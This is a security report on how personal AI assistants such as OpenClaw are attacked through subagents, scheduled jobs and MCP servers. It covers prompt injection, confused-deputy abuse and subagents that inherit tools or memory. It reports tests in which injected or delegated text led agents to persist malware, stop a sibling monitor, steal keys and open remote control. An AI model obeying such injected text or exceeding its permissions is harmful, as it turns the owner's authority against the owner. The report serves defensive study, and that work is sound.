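# Subagents, scheduled jobs and external MCP servers as attack surfaces of personal AI assistants

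## What a personal AI assistant is and how it can be attacked

A personal AI assistant is a language model with standing access to one person's accounts, files and devices, and it can act on that person's behalf. It can read and answer mail, check its user in for a flight, edit documents and run commands on a computer. Three features extend what it can do. It can start subagents, which are separate model runs that each take on part of a job. It can run scheduled jobs with nobody at the keyboard. It can also call tools that outside programs offer through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to other software. Each feature also enlarges the assistant's attack surface, which is the set of points where an outsider can influence it or extract data from it.

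The best-documented case is OpenClaw, a free and open-source assistant. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger wrote the first version in November 2025 as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. By 30 January 2026, it had more than 100,000 stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *The lobster sheds its shell for the third time* (Padmanabhan, 2026). *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) put the count above 330,000 a few months later, and in August *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026) called it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. Steinberger had told the news agency AFP that he deliberately kept installation awkward so that people would read about the risks first (Dawn, *OpenClaw creator says AI agent future is coming*). Version 2.0, released at the end of August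 2026, simplified setup and changed memory, automations, plugins and security (InfoQ, 2026, *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents*). Because defaults can change between versions, those given below are from the documentation online in late 2026 unless another date appears.

### From a message to an action

OpenClaw is built around one long-lived process, the gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the gateway connects to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and other chat channels, to the owner's control apps, and to paired devices that may provide a camera, a screen recorder or a location. It also emits the events for scheduled work.

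Suppose someone has set up such an assistant to handle their email. It reads the inbox, can reply to messages, and writes a briefing at 07:00 every morning. When a message raises a question that needs research, the assistant hands it to subagents that search the web. It keeps its notes on another company's server, which it reaches over MCP. This setup is ordinary, and the rest of the report uses it as the running example.

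The owner asks on WhatsApp whether the plumber has confirmed Thursday. The gateway checks that it accepts messages from this sender, finds the session (one conversation or run, with its own message history) and starts a run. The harness, the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions, then handles the run. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the stages as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence. Context assembly matters most for security. In this stage, the harness combines a system prompt with the message history and the new message, and sends them to the model with the available tools. The system prompt contains OpenClaw's base instructions, descriptions of installed skills, files from the workspace and settings for the run.

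The model can only produce text, so it cannot open the mailbox itself. It writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request, in this case to search the mail for "plumber". The harness checks the arguments against the tool's schema, applies any policy the owner has set, and runs the search. It then appends the result to the conversation as text and calls the model again. The model may make another tool call to open one of the messages before it answers. The run ends when the model replies without a tool call, and the stored transcript is available to the next run.

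By this point the plumber's email sits in the same stream of text as the owner's question. Anthropic's documentation for its toolkit for building agents on Claude models describes one message type, the user message, for both tool results and anything the user types during a run. The harness receives only the model's resulting request, and a call to send an email looks the same whether the owner's wish or a sentence in the plumber's email led the model to write it.

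### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text in material a model reads that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, named it after SQL injection, an older database attack that also relies on mixing trusted and untrusted text. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that prompt injection works because models receive all input as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. He distinguishes prompt injection, which harms the user, from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce output its maker forbids, embarrassing the vendor.

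Newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 crowdsourced contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 agent scenarios, in which 0.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models have since been overtaken, and robustness in the contest rose with capability within a model family. But the contest counted an attack as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so attacks that worked visibly counted as failures. Email is also nearly free to send, and at a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who sends two hundred messages can expect one to work. *Prompt injection* also cites published success rates above 80% against state-of-the-art defenses once a human attacker adapts to them.

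As a defense, OpenClaw wraps fetched pages, emails and documents in markers that label them as untrusted, and strips out special tokens that some self-hosted models would read as the start of a new speaker's turn. MITRE (2026), an American research organization that catalogs attack techniques, describes a similar attack. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page that abused OpenClaw's control tokens and led the model to call an unrestricted execution tool without the user noticing. Stripping tokens blocks one kind of forgery, but the untrusted label is itself text and helps only to the extent that the model follows it.

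A personal AI assistant can become a confused deputy, an older security term for a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority. For example, if a stranger's email persuades the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset emails, every login check along the way passes because the assistant is allowed to read them, even though the stranger is not. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes the same situation without using the term when it states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority. Prompt injection extends that authority to people whose words the assistant reads, even if they can't message it directly.

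A flaw in OpenClaw shows how an attacker could exploit permissions a model already has, without breaking into the tools it uses. OpenClaw gives the model a tool for changing the gateway's own settings, with a guard meant to block changes to dangerous ones. The guard relied on a list of forbidden settings that developers maintained by hand, and the list did not keep up as the software grew. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, a prompt-injected model with access to this owner-only tool could make lasting changes to settings for command execution, network traffic and credential forwarding.

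OpenClaw's maintainers accept that the model can be manipulated. They say to decide first who may talk to the assistant, then where it may act, and to rely on the model last. They also close bug reports that show only a prompt injection, with no bypass of a policy, a login or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a run can reach). This is a defensible way to sort bug reports, since no patch makes a model immune, but it means that an injection that stays within the assistant's permissions does not count as a vulnerability. Those permissions are wide. With the default settings for a single trusted owner, commands run on the host machine without approval prompts. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, labeled "1.0-draft", lists a Docker sandbox as the default, while the project's guidance on prompt injection describes sandboxing as opt-in. The guidance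 is more detailed and fits the command settings better, so an owner who has changed nothing should assume there is no sandbox.

### Three dangerous capabilities and a fourth

The damage an injection can do depends on what the assistant can reach. Willison names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate outward. A request to a website, an image that loads from one, or a link the user clicks can all carry stolen text out. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found attacks of this type, including ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Vendors mostly fixed them quickly, usually by closing the outward channel. A person who assembles an assistant from separate tools has no vendor to do that. In the example, the mailbox alone provides all three capabilities, because it holds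 private messages, accepts text from strangers and can send mail.

The rule addresses only data theft. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three aims an attacker may have: redirecting the assistant to other work, extracting data, and destructive actions such as deleting files. Deleting the owner's files requires hostile text and a tool that can delete, but no outward channel, so cutting that channel does not prevent it.

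Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (January 2026) proposed a fourth capability, persistent memory. Unlike the other three, memory isn't necessary for stealing data, and the company itself calls it an accelerant. It lets an attack extend over more than one run, so an instruction that arrives in a forwarded message can stay in the assistant's context and take effect a week later. The HiddenLayer demonstration supports this, since its script planted instructions in future system prompts and let the attacker send new commands from a remote server. Palo Alto Networks also describes an attack in which harmless-looking fragments collect in memory and later combine, but doesn't demonstrate it. The company faults OpenClaw for storing web text, user commands and skill output in the same way, without recording where each came from. MITRE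 makes the same criticism, but its table repeats the company's wording, so it is not an independent observation.

### What each feature adds

A subagent is a separate model run that another run, the parent, starts to do part of its work. Several subagents can research at once, which saves the owner time, and the parent does not have to read every page they open. Each subagent's report is a new input, which the parent receives as the result of its own request, although much of the content may come from websites nobody has vetted. Subagents also add new authority because they can make their own tool calls, and products differ in how much of the parent's permission they pass down. Delegation can also serve as a defense. OpenClaw recommends giving untrusted material to a reader agent that has no tools, or only read-only ones, and passing just its summary to the main agent. An attacker may still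 influence the summary, but the reader agent, which reads the attacker's exact words, can do little with them.

Scheduled jobs are stored tasks that the harness starts at a set time or interval, such as a daily briefing at 07:00. The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture* attributes the apparent initiative of such assistants to more kinds of input feeding the same loop. For the briefing, that input is whatever reached the inbox overnight. If the owner also sets up an inbound trigger, so that each new email starts a run, the sender decides when the assistant works. The run has the owner's authority, but the owner may be asleep and unable to catch a strange request. For Gmail triggers, OpenClaw gives each message its own session, which keeps the conversations separate, but the agent keeps all its tool and workspace permissions.

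An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to an assistant over the Model Context Protocol. With one, the owner of the example assistant can add a notes service without writing the connection. The text of the server's tool descriptions and results enters the model's context. The server also receives whatever the model puts into its tool calls, which for a notes tool will include pieces of private mail. If the server runs on the owner's computer, it may have the owner's permissions there, and if it runs elsewhere, it may hold a login to one of the owner's accounts. Willison complains that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources, which brings the three capabilities together without anyone having decided to do so. A single server can also provide all three. GitHub's official server could read public issues, which anyone can file, and could also access private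 code and publish what it found there. OpenClaw's threat model includes MCP servers in its scope, but none of its five trust boundaries mentions them.

### Who the attackers are

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by access: remote attackers, those who already have an account on the machine, and those who combine both methods. Jin and colleagues sort them by point of entry: a chat channel, a document or web page, a skill, a device that poses as one of the owner's, or another user of the same system. Three attackers matter most for subagents, scheduled jobs and MCP servers.

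The first attacker is a stranger who can send an email or publish a web page. This attacker has no access to the machine and, as Shan and colleagues point out, depends entirely on the assistant processing the planted text. The stranger is also the hardest attacker to shut out. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and don't process the message. This protects the chat window but not the inbox, where reading messages from strangers is part of the assistant's job, or the websites that subagents visit. If the assistant prepares a daily briefing, the stranger doesn't even have to guess when it will next look.

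An attacker who controls a malicious or compromised MCP server has an advantage over a stranger, because the owner has already connected the server and the model already reads what it returns. The operator may have intended harm from the start, or someone may have taken over an honest service later. An honest server can also pass on a hostile note, but then the attacker is a stranger who doesn't control the server. Owners have little information to help them choose a server. MITRE describes an experiment in which researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill, another kind of add-on for OpenClaw. The skill was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour, partly because flaws in the registry's interface created false trust in it.

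Someone who can reach the gateway over the network may not need to fool the model. MITRE reports that in January 2026 a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet. The researcher read credentials for connected services from the configuration file and gained full control of the assistant's container by giving the assistant instructions through its chat window. On a regular installation the gateway now listens only on a local address, but container images still default to an exposed one. Even a local gateway can be attacked through the owner's browser, which runs on the same machine. The flaw CVE-2026-25253 let a web page, after one click on a malicious link, connect to the local gateway, change the configuration, switch off confirmation prompts and run commands outside the sandbox. Wang and colleagues cite an Oasis Security report of a web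 page that could hijack a local OpenClaw during ordinary browsing, without a browser plugin or any explicit action by the user. OpenClaw's trust model treats anyone who can change the gateway's configuration as a trusted operator, so an intruder who can change it has the same standing as the owner.

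## What a subagent inherits when it is created

If the owner asks whether the price for a new boiler in the plumber's email is fair, the assistant can search the web itself or start a subagent to search while it continues with the mail. For a subagent, the harness must determine how much of the conversation it sees, which tools it may call and whose credentials it may use. Each of these choices affects how much an attacker who has already influenced the parent assistant can reach.

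### How OpenClaw starts a subagent

The parent creates a subagent by calling the `sessions_spawn` tool. The only required argument is the text of the task. The parent may also choose a model, a time limit, a working directory, or another of the owner's configured agents to do the work. The call immediately returns an identifier for the run, so the parent can continue while the child works.

An assistant can delegate only if its tool policy, the list of tools a given run may or may not call, allows `sessions_spawn`. The ready-made profile for messaging assistants lacks this tool in the May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* but includes it in the September version of OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*. If an owner chose that profile in spring because it was narrow, an update may therefore have given the assistant the ability to delegate.

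The gateway then opens a session for the subagent, under a key that contains the agent's identifier. An agent here is a configured identity with its own workspace and credential store, and it can have many sessions. By default, a subagent runs under the same agent as its parent. It can run under a different one only if the owner has allowlisted that agent.

OpenClaw has two modes for handling the parent's conversation history when it creates a subagent. An isolated child starts with an empty transcript, while a forked child starts with a copy of the parent's transcript, including the user's latest message and the results of any tools the parent has already run. As of October 2026, OpenClaw isolates ordinary subagents unless the parent asks for a fork, but forks by default when it ties the subagent to a chat thread. The owner can talk directly to a thread-bound subagent because replies in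 that thread go to the child instead of the parent. If the parent's transcript exceeds about 100,000 tokens, OpenClaw isolates the child instead of forking it. In the boiler example, an isolated child receives a question about prices, while a forked child also receives the text of every email the parent opened in that conversation.

The task follows any copied history as a user message, the same type of message that carries the owner's own requests.

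OpenClaw loads instruction files from the agent's workspace into a subagent's context, even when the subagent is isolated. In version 2026.3.7, subagents received only AGENTS.md, which holds standing instructions, and TOOLS.md, which holds notes on tools. The documentation online in late May listed three more files, covering the assistant's persona, its identity and the user. A change in the 2026.5.24 beta cut the default back to two files, which OpenClaw said was meant to keep personal and memory files out of delegated workers. This is good for privacy, but anything someone manages to write into AGENTS.md still reaches every later subagent of that agent, even if that subagent's transcript is clean. Subagents also get a shorter system prompt, which by July omitted the sections on memory, messaging and the user's identity but kept those on tools, safety and skills.

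### Which tools and credentials the child gets

OpenClaw gives a subagent the tools allowed by its parent's policy, or by another agent's policy if the parent chose that agent, minus a fixed set. As of late October, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy*, every subagent loses the tools for changing the gateway's settings, creating scheduled jobs and sending messages to other sessions. Ordinary background subagents also lose the tool for messaging people, so their results go back to the parent. The owner can remove more tools through a setting, but cannot use that setting to restore a tool removed at an earlier stage.

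Unless the owner has picked a restrictive profile, a subagent still has the tools for running commands, editing files and browsing, along with installed plugins. A subagent that only needs to compare boiler prices can run a shell command if its parent could. Removing the messaging tool doesn't stop it from sending data out, because it can do that with a command or a web request.

The restrictions also depend on the kind of session. A parent can make its child "visible", which creates a lasting session that the owner can open from the dashboard and steer. In September OpenClaw denied the messaging tool to visible children as well. In October it allowed them that tool but kept the other removals. By late November it had exempted visible sessions from all the built-in removals, though restrictions set by the owner, the sandbox or the chat channel still apply. The November text mentions messaging,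 session and conversation tools as examples of what visible sessions can use. It doesn't mention the tools for gateway settings and scheduled jobs, but those are among the same built-in removals, so an owner who wants them blocked should deny them explicitly.

A child can have tools that its parent lacks. An owner may want a "front-door" agent that talks to people but cannot run commands, and a separate coding agent that can. The `delegateToolsTo` setting lets the first agent hand work to the second without passing on its own tool denials. Only the owner can grant this, and only for named agents. Global, sender and sandbox restrictions still apply. This is a sensible way to split the work, but an injection in the front-door agent may reach a command line through a request to the coding agent.

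OpenClaw looks up credentials by agent, not by session. In September, OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* explained that the system loads the credential store of the agent named in the child's session key and adds a shared set as a fallback. If an entry is in both, the agent's own version takes precedence. In May the fallback was the main agent's credentials. Because the merge only adds entries, a research agent created with an empty store can still use the shared credentials. According to the documentation, OpenClaw does not yet support fully isolated credentials for each agent.

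### Why a sandboxed parent cannot start an unsandboxed child

If the parent runs in a sandbox, `sessions_spawn` rejects any child that would run outside one. Without this rule, instructions on a hostile web page could get a sandboxed agent to start a child on the host machine and have it run a command that the sandbox blocks. The parent would need only permission to start subagents, not an exploit. A stricter option requires the child to run in a sandbox even if the parent doesn't.

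By default, though, a subagent inherits its parent's sandbox settings, so it gets no protection if the parent is unsandboxed. The default settings probably include no sandbox, in which case the rule never applies.

OpenClaw applies similar reasoning to the people who message it. If a chat channel's policy restricts what a particular sender may do, any subagent started by that sender's requests must belong to the same agent and have the same restricted tools and workspace. Otherwise a guest in a group chat could get around the restriction by asking for a subagent.

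Such rules have to cover every way of creating a child, and for a time OpenClaw's missed one. OpenClaw can start outside coding agents, such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, through an interface called ACP. OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026) records that before version 2026.4.22 a restricted subagent could start ACP children that did not inherit its limits on depth, number of children, scope of control or permitted target agents. The entry rates the flaw as low severity, 2.3 out of 10. By October, OpenClaw refused ACP spawns from restricted senders if it could not enforce the inherited tool and file restrictions.

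### A formal model of inheritance

In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) set out rules for what a subagent should inherit, then look for cases where real assistants break them. They assume an attacker has already compromised one agent, for instance through a malicious email, and ask how far the damage can spread.

In the model, the agents form a tree with the main agent, a₀, at the root, and every other agent has exactly one parent. A is the set of agents and E is the set of parent-child links, so (a, b) ∈ E means that a started b. Each agent a has a memory m(a), a role ρ(a), such as planning or retrieval, and a set of capabilities κ(a), such as starting or stopping children. τ(r) is the set of tools and services that agents with role r are authorized to use. Security means that three conditions, called invariants, always hold.

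The memory invariant limits what a child b can know from its parent a, depending on the mode of inheritance:

- full inheritance: m(b) ⊆ m(a)
- partial inheritance: m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b), where σ(a, b) is the part of m(a) that the parent selected
- no inheritance: m(b) = ∅

The resource invariant is Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)), meaning that a child can reach only what its role authorizes. The termination invariant is

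Terminate(a, b) ⇒ kill ∈ κ(a) and ((a, b) ∈ E or a = a₀).

Under the paper's formula, an agent can stop another only if it has the capability to do so and is either the other's parent or the main agent. The paper's prose is looser and also describes a parent as able to stop any of its descendants.

Two features of the model affect how to read the results. First, the resource invariant compares a child with its role, not with its parent, so a child could have more power than its parent and still satisfy it. Attenuation, the rule that delegated permissions may narrow but never widen, enters only with the paper's proposed remedy. Second, a harness without roles has no τ to satisfy. The paper acknowledges that its model doesn't cover systems in which all agents share the same capabilities, and an ordinary OpenClaw subagent comes close to that description because it runs under its parent's identity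 with most of its parent's tools. For OpenClaw, "violates the resource invariant" therefore means that it doesn't do something the paper says it should. The paper makes a good case, but it is a criticism of the design rather than a report of a bug in the usual sense.

### The four flaws and the tests

Cai and colleagues ran their demonstrations on OpenClaw "Version 3.13" in an Ubuntu container and communicated with the agents through a Discord server. They kept most default settings but enabled command-line access. In each test, they typed the instructions themselves, playing the role of an attacker who had already gained access. They describe what happened in each demonstration but give no success rates.

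To test inherited memory, researchers gave the main agent a standing rule to read a particular file and report its contents whenever a user message contained a certain keyword. They then had it start a subagent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. After changing the file, they sent the keyword to the subagent, which read the file and reported the new text, although nobody had told it about the rule or the file. Because the text had changed, the subagent could not have been repeating an old answer from a copied transcript. The researchers call the inheritance "live", but the test doesn't establish this, because a subagent given a single copy of the rule at the start would also have reported the new text when it opened the file.

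The second flaw is the lack of resource limits. The researchers started a subagent with a prompt unrelated to running programs, then told it to run a script disguised as an audio file and set the script to start at every login. The subagent did both, OpenClaw didn't block or flag any step, and the script ran again after a reboot. This confirms that a subagent with a narrow job keeps broad powers, but it doesn't show that delegation added any, since the parent had the same command-line access.

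The argument that subagents can act on stale state is stronger than the test of it. A forked child starts with a snapshot of its parent's memory. If the owner later removes a malicious instruction from the parent's context, or corrects an honest mistake there, the child still has the old copy and may act on it. In the demonstration, the main agent checked that a shared file was marked safe and recorded the result, while a subagent overwrote the file to mark it compromised, so the record no longer matched the file. This is a race between checking something and using it, which can affect any two programs that share a file. The demonstration did not cover a child that carried on with an instruction its parent had dropped.

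According to OpenClaw's documentation, in September a subagent copied the tool permissions of the person who requested it when it started, and kept them even if the owner later changed the rules for that sender. Global, agent and sandbox restrictions still applied in their current form. A full reset of the parent's conversation is a partial remedy, since it cancels the parent's unfinished subagents. An owner who finds an injection should therefore reset the conversation rather than just delete the injected message, which leaves the subagents running.

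In the last test, the main agent started two subagents to follow the price of Bitcoin. One, the reporter, gave an update every half hour and could hold a conversation. The other, the tracker, updated the price every ten seconds. When the researchers told the reporter to stop the tracker, it did, although the two were siblings and neither had authority over the other. An attacker could use this to shut down a subagent that was monitoring for trouble. The paper attributes the act to the reporter's "reasoning process" rather than a particular tool call, but some tool must have carried out the request. If it was a session tool, OpenClaw has since documented a fix. By September, a subagent at the bottom of the tree could not cancel work that another session owned, and by October, cancelling a run required control over it. If the reporter used the command line, those rules may not help.

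The paper compares OpenClaw with Hermes, an open-source assistant from Nous Research, and Agent Zero, an open-source framework. It explains how the designs of Hermes and Agent Zero relate to each flaw, but doesn't describe demonstrations on them like those on OpenClaw.

| Flaw | OpenClaw | Hermes | Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited memory | Demonstrated | Limited to what the parent puts in the child's prompt | Limited to what the parent puts in the child's prompt |
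| No limits by role | Demonstrated | Present, but harder to exploit; asks the user before some critical commands | Present, but harder to exploit |
| Stale state | Demonstrated with a shared file | Present while a task runs | Present while a task runs |
| Stopping a sibling | Demonstrated | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Hermes and Agent Zero avoid the last flaw because they have no subagents that hold a continuing conversation. Cai and colleagues conclude that the two are safer mostly because they do less, and that each new feature could bring the same problems. They are also unimpressed by Hermes's confirmation prompts, which rely on keyword matching and leave the decision to a user who may not understand it.

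The researchers then repeated the attacks with models from five other vendors: MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. All five reproduced the core behavior. The researchers infer that the fault lies in the harness, which is right, since a harness that doesn't check permissions will carry out any model's tool calls. But the tests can't support their further claim that changing the model "provides no meaningful security improvement". Newer models have since surpassed the ones tested, and the researchers gave their orders as a user, whose instructions a model should normally follow. The tests also assume that the initial compromise has already happened, and a model that is good at ignoring commands in a stranger's email might make that compromise much rarer.

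### Does OpenClaw copy the whole conversation?

Cai and colleagues write that an OpenClaw subagent in practice receives its parent's complete state, including the chat history. But according to the documentation shipped with version 2026.5.7, from the same month as the paper, subagents get an isolated transcript by default. The documentation also describes an exception for thread-bound subagents, which fork the conversation, and this probably explains the conflict.

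OpenClaw numbers its releases by date, so "Version 3.13" is almost certainly 2026.3.13, from mid-March. By then, users could talk to subagents in their own Discord threads, according to OpenClaw's *Thread Bound Subagents* (2026), a design plan marked as implemented on 21 February. A March code change, OpenClaw's *fix(session): prevent silent overflow on parent thread forks*, describes new thread sessions as inheriting the parent's transcript unless it exceeded 100,000 tokens. The researchers used Discord, and they compare their "session-based" subagents, which inherited everything, to threads in a messaging app. The option for a parent to request a fork for any subagent seems to have come later, since Hex's *OpenClaw 2026.4.23*, a post on an independent guide to the software, presents forked subagents as new in that release.

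So the researchers most likely tested subagents in threads, where copying was and still is the default. The documentation's general rule concerns background subagents. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't name the thread setting, but it fits the paper's qualification that "task-oriented" subagents, which do one job and report back, receive a malicious instruction only if it ends up in their starting prompt. The paper's broader statement about OpenClaw is too strong for the ordinary background subagent in the boiler example.

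By the paper's definition, copying everything breaks the memory invariant only if the child was meant to inherit less. A thread that continues a conversation arguably needs the conversation history. The joke-telling subagent did not need it, but OpenClaw copied it anyway because its default depends on the type of session, not the task. Owners can now change that default, and a parent can request that a particular child start without the history.

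Starting a subagent without its parent's history prevents it from accidentally inheriting a malicious instruction in that history. The instruction can still reach the subagent if the compromised parent writes it into the task, or if it is in AGENTS.md or another file that both agents can read.

### The proposed remedies

Cai and colleagues propose a remedy for each flaw and describe how it would have blocked their demonstrations, but they report no implementation or test. They informed the maintainers of the affected software before publishing.

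The first is a capability registry, which covers both resource limits and termination. When a parent starts a child, the registry records the tools and powers that the child's role allows. The record can't change afterward, and a parent can't grant anything it lacks. The harness checks every tool call against the record before running it. For example, a price-research subagent would have web search but no command line, so an attempt to run a script would fail even if the model had been persuaded to try it. The paper states as a theorem, without a proof, that children stay within their recorded permissions. This follows almost directly from the assumption that every action passes through the check. Whether the registry helps depends on how carefully someone defines the roles. A role with a general command line would give an attacker most of what they could want, possibly including a way to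 stop a sibling's process without calling any tool labeled "kill".

The second is role-based memory selection. The harness would divide the parent's memory into segments, label each as public, task-local or privileged, and copy only those within the child's clearance. In the keyword test, the rule would count as local to the main agent's task, so the joke-telling subagent would not receive it. The paper leaves accurate labeling to future work and doesn't discuss a deeper problem. The labels describe how sensitive a segment is, but defending against prompt injection requires knowing whether it can be trusted. Text from an attacker's public web page is not sensitive, so it could get the lowest label and pass to every child. To stop it, the harness would also need to record provenance, meaning where each piece of text came from and who wrote it.

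For stale state, the paper proposes a shared log that the harness can add entries to but nobody can delete from. When the parent withdraws a piece of context, the harness records the revocation in the log, and a child checks the log before acting on its own copy. The paper acknowledges that a model that finds a revocation may still respond unpredictably, so a stronger version would have the harness reject any action based on outdated information. The formal check looks only for revocations, but the file in the paper's demonstration changed through an ordinary update, so the check would miss that change. The accompanying explanation says updates should also trigger a new check, and an implementation would have to follow that explanation. Even then, the log can help only after someone has noticed the malicious text and revoked it.

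### How Claude Code and Codex limit subagents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, comes closer to the role-based limits that Cai and colleagues want. Users can define specialized subagents, give each its own system prompt, restrict which tools it can use, and reuse the definitions across projects. A user could define a web researcher without command-line access, and that limit would apply to every subagent of that type. Unlike the proposed registry, this limit depends on the user writing the definition.

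Claude Code subagents can now inherit more of the conversation history. Since version 2.1.232, released in August 2026, Anthropic (2026) has enabled "fork mode" by default in interactive sessions. This lets the model request a subagent that receives the full conversation, so the user doesn't have to explain the context again, but the subagent also receives any hostile text in that conversation. Since June, when Anthropic allowed subagents to start their own subagents, such text can spread to those as well.

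When OpenAI's Codex runs as the engine beneath an OpenClaw agent, both systems limit what a subagent can do. OpenClaw decides whose authority the subagent carries, and by default a subagent that Codex starts keeps the authority of the person who made the original request. File access depends on which system's tools the subagent uses. OpenClaw's file tools can also write to other registered working copies of the same repository, whereas Codex's editing tools can change a copy only if it is the subagent's working directory. A forked subagent on Codex receives the results of the parent's earlier tool calls with secrets unmasked, so if the parent has opened an email containing a password-reset link, the subagent has the link too.

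## How untrusted text gains authority when work is delegated

Even a subagent that starts with an empty transcript gets its task from the parent agent, which may have based the task on a stranger's email. The task arrives as a user message. Developers train models to act on user messages and to treat text from tools as information, so delegation can give the stranger's words more influence than they had when the parent agent read them.

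### The instruction hierarchy

The instruction hierarchy ranks message types by how much a model should trust them. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) orders them, from most to least trusted, as system, developer, user and tool. System messages can contain safety policies, developer messages come from whoever built the product, and tool messages contain whatever a tool returned, such as a web page or an email. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one, and should ignore malicious commands in tool output.

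OpenAI teaches this ranking through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct behavior. In each exercise, a higher-ranked message sets a simple rule, such as answering only yes or no, and a lower-ranked message is written to make the model break it. A short script checks the reply, so the training doesn't depend on another model's judgment. This training raised the score of a version of GPT-5 Mini from 0.83 to 0.95 on a test of conflicts between developer and user messages, but its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. The model also resisted prompt injection better on two benchmarks.

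Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets a looser ranking. Anthropic comes first, then operators, who build products on Claude, and then users, but this order is not strict. Tool results, documents and search results have no rank, and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information.

Anthropic's API sends tool results inside user messages, but in a marked block that separates them from what the user typed. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen et al., 2026) therefore counts them as tool output. The hierarchy depends on such labels being accurate, because the model receives the harness's label for a piece of text but no record of where the text came from.

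### How text moves up a level

He and colleagues reduce the various message types to three levels:

tool < user < system

Their system level includes developer messages and the standing instructions of custom subagents. For a piece of text c, P(c) is the level at which it first enters the assistant. Pₖ(c) is the level the harness gives it the k-th time it carries the text into a new context. Escalation occurs when

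Pₖ(c) > P(c).

The model receives the text with its current level, Pₖ(c), and has no access to its original level, P(c). The original level depends on how the text arrives, not on which file contains it. For example, AGENTS.md is at the user level when Codex loads it automatically and at the system level when OpenCode does. If a model opens an ordinary file of the same name with a file-reading tool, the text is at the tool level.

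As a harmless example, suppose the plumber's email quotes a price for a boiler and recommends comparing it only with models that have a ten-year warranty. The owner asks whether the price is fair, and the assistant delegates the research.

| Context | Form of the advice | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Main assistant, after opening the email | A recommendation in the plumber's message | Tool |
| Subagent, when it starts | "Compare boiler prices. Only include models with a ten-year warranty." | User |
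| Custom price-research subagent, if the assistant saves the rule in its definition | A standing rule for every price comparison | System |

The main assistant could see that the advice came from a plumber selling a boiler. The subagent can't, because it receives only a requirement that appears to come from the user. It will leave out cheaper boilers with shorter warranties, which may make the plumber's price look better. Although nobody has attacked anything, text from a tool now has the user's authority. The paper's definition counts that as an escalation, whether or not any harm follows.

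The definition is harder to apply than the formula suggests, because it requires c to be the same text throughout, and here the parent has turned a recommendation into a requirement. Anyone checking real transcripts would have to decide when a paraphrase still counts as the plumber's sentence.

There is also a good reason for the harness to raise the level, since a well-trained subagent would have no instruction to follow if the whole task arrived as tool output. None of the three levels fits an assistant that speaks for its owner, and He and colleagues leave model output unranked. Anthropic resolves this by treating a Claude model that directs subagents as their operator, their user, or both. This makes delegation work, but it also gives authority to whatever the parent has taken from the text it read.

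In ordinary prompt injection, the hostile text stays at the tool level, and the attacker tries to persuade the model to follow it anyway. In a role-confusion attack, the text imitates the markers of a higher level. Harnesses can strip forged markers, but that doesn't help with escalation, because the harness itself has put the text in a genuine user message. Better training on the hierarchy doesn't help either, because a subagent that follows the task is already obeying the hierarchy correctly, given the labels it receives.

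### Attacks on six coding harnesses

He and colleagues tested six coding harnesses, each with one model. In every test, the user wanted to set up and start a harmless to-do application, but an attacker had written files in its code repository. The attacker couldn't change the user's request, the tool permissions or the approval settings. The attacker's 13 objectives included stealing a service's key, sending a phishing email, deleting a database, stopping a security monitor and opening the machine to remote control. The researchers left the harmful code in plain text, so a model that read it could recognize what the code did.

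In a direct comparison using Codex, GPT-5.5 read a request in the repository to start a server that would accept commands from outsiders. It identified the request as dangerous and refused. When a subagent running the same model received the same request as a user message, it started the server.

As a baseline, the researchers tried three published injection techniques that left the hostile text at the tool level, up to ten times each. They then ran the attacks through delegation. The table covers runs in which the harness executed the model's tool calls without further review. The baseline column shows each harness's result against the most successful of the three.

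| Harness and model | Baseline: objectives achieved | With delegation: objectives achieved | Success per attempt | Success once text was elevated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% | 100% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% | 96.2% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% | 100% |
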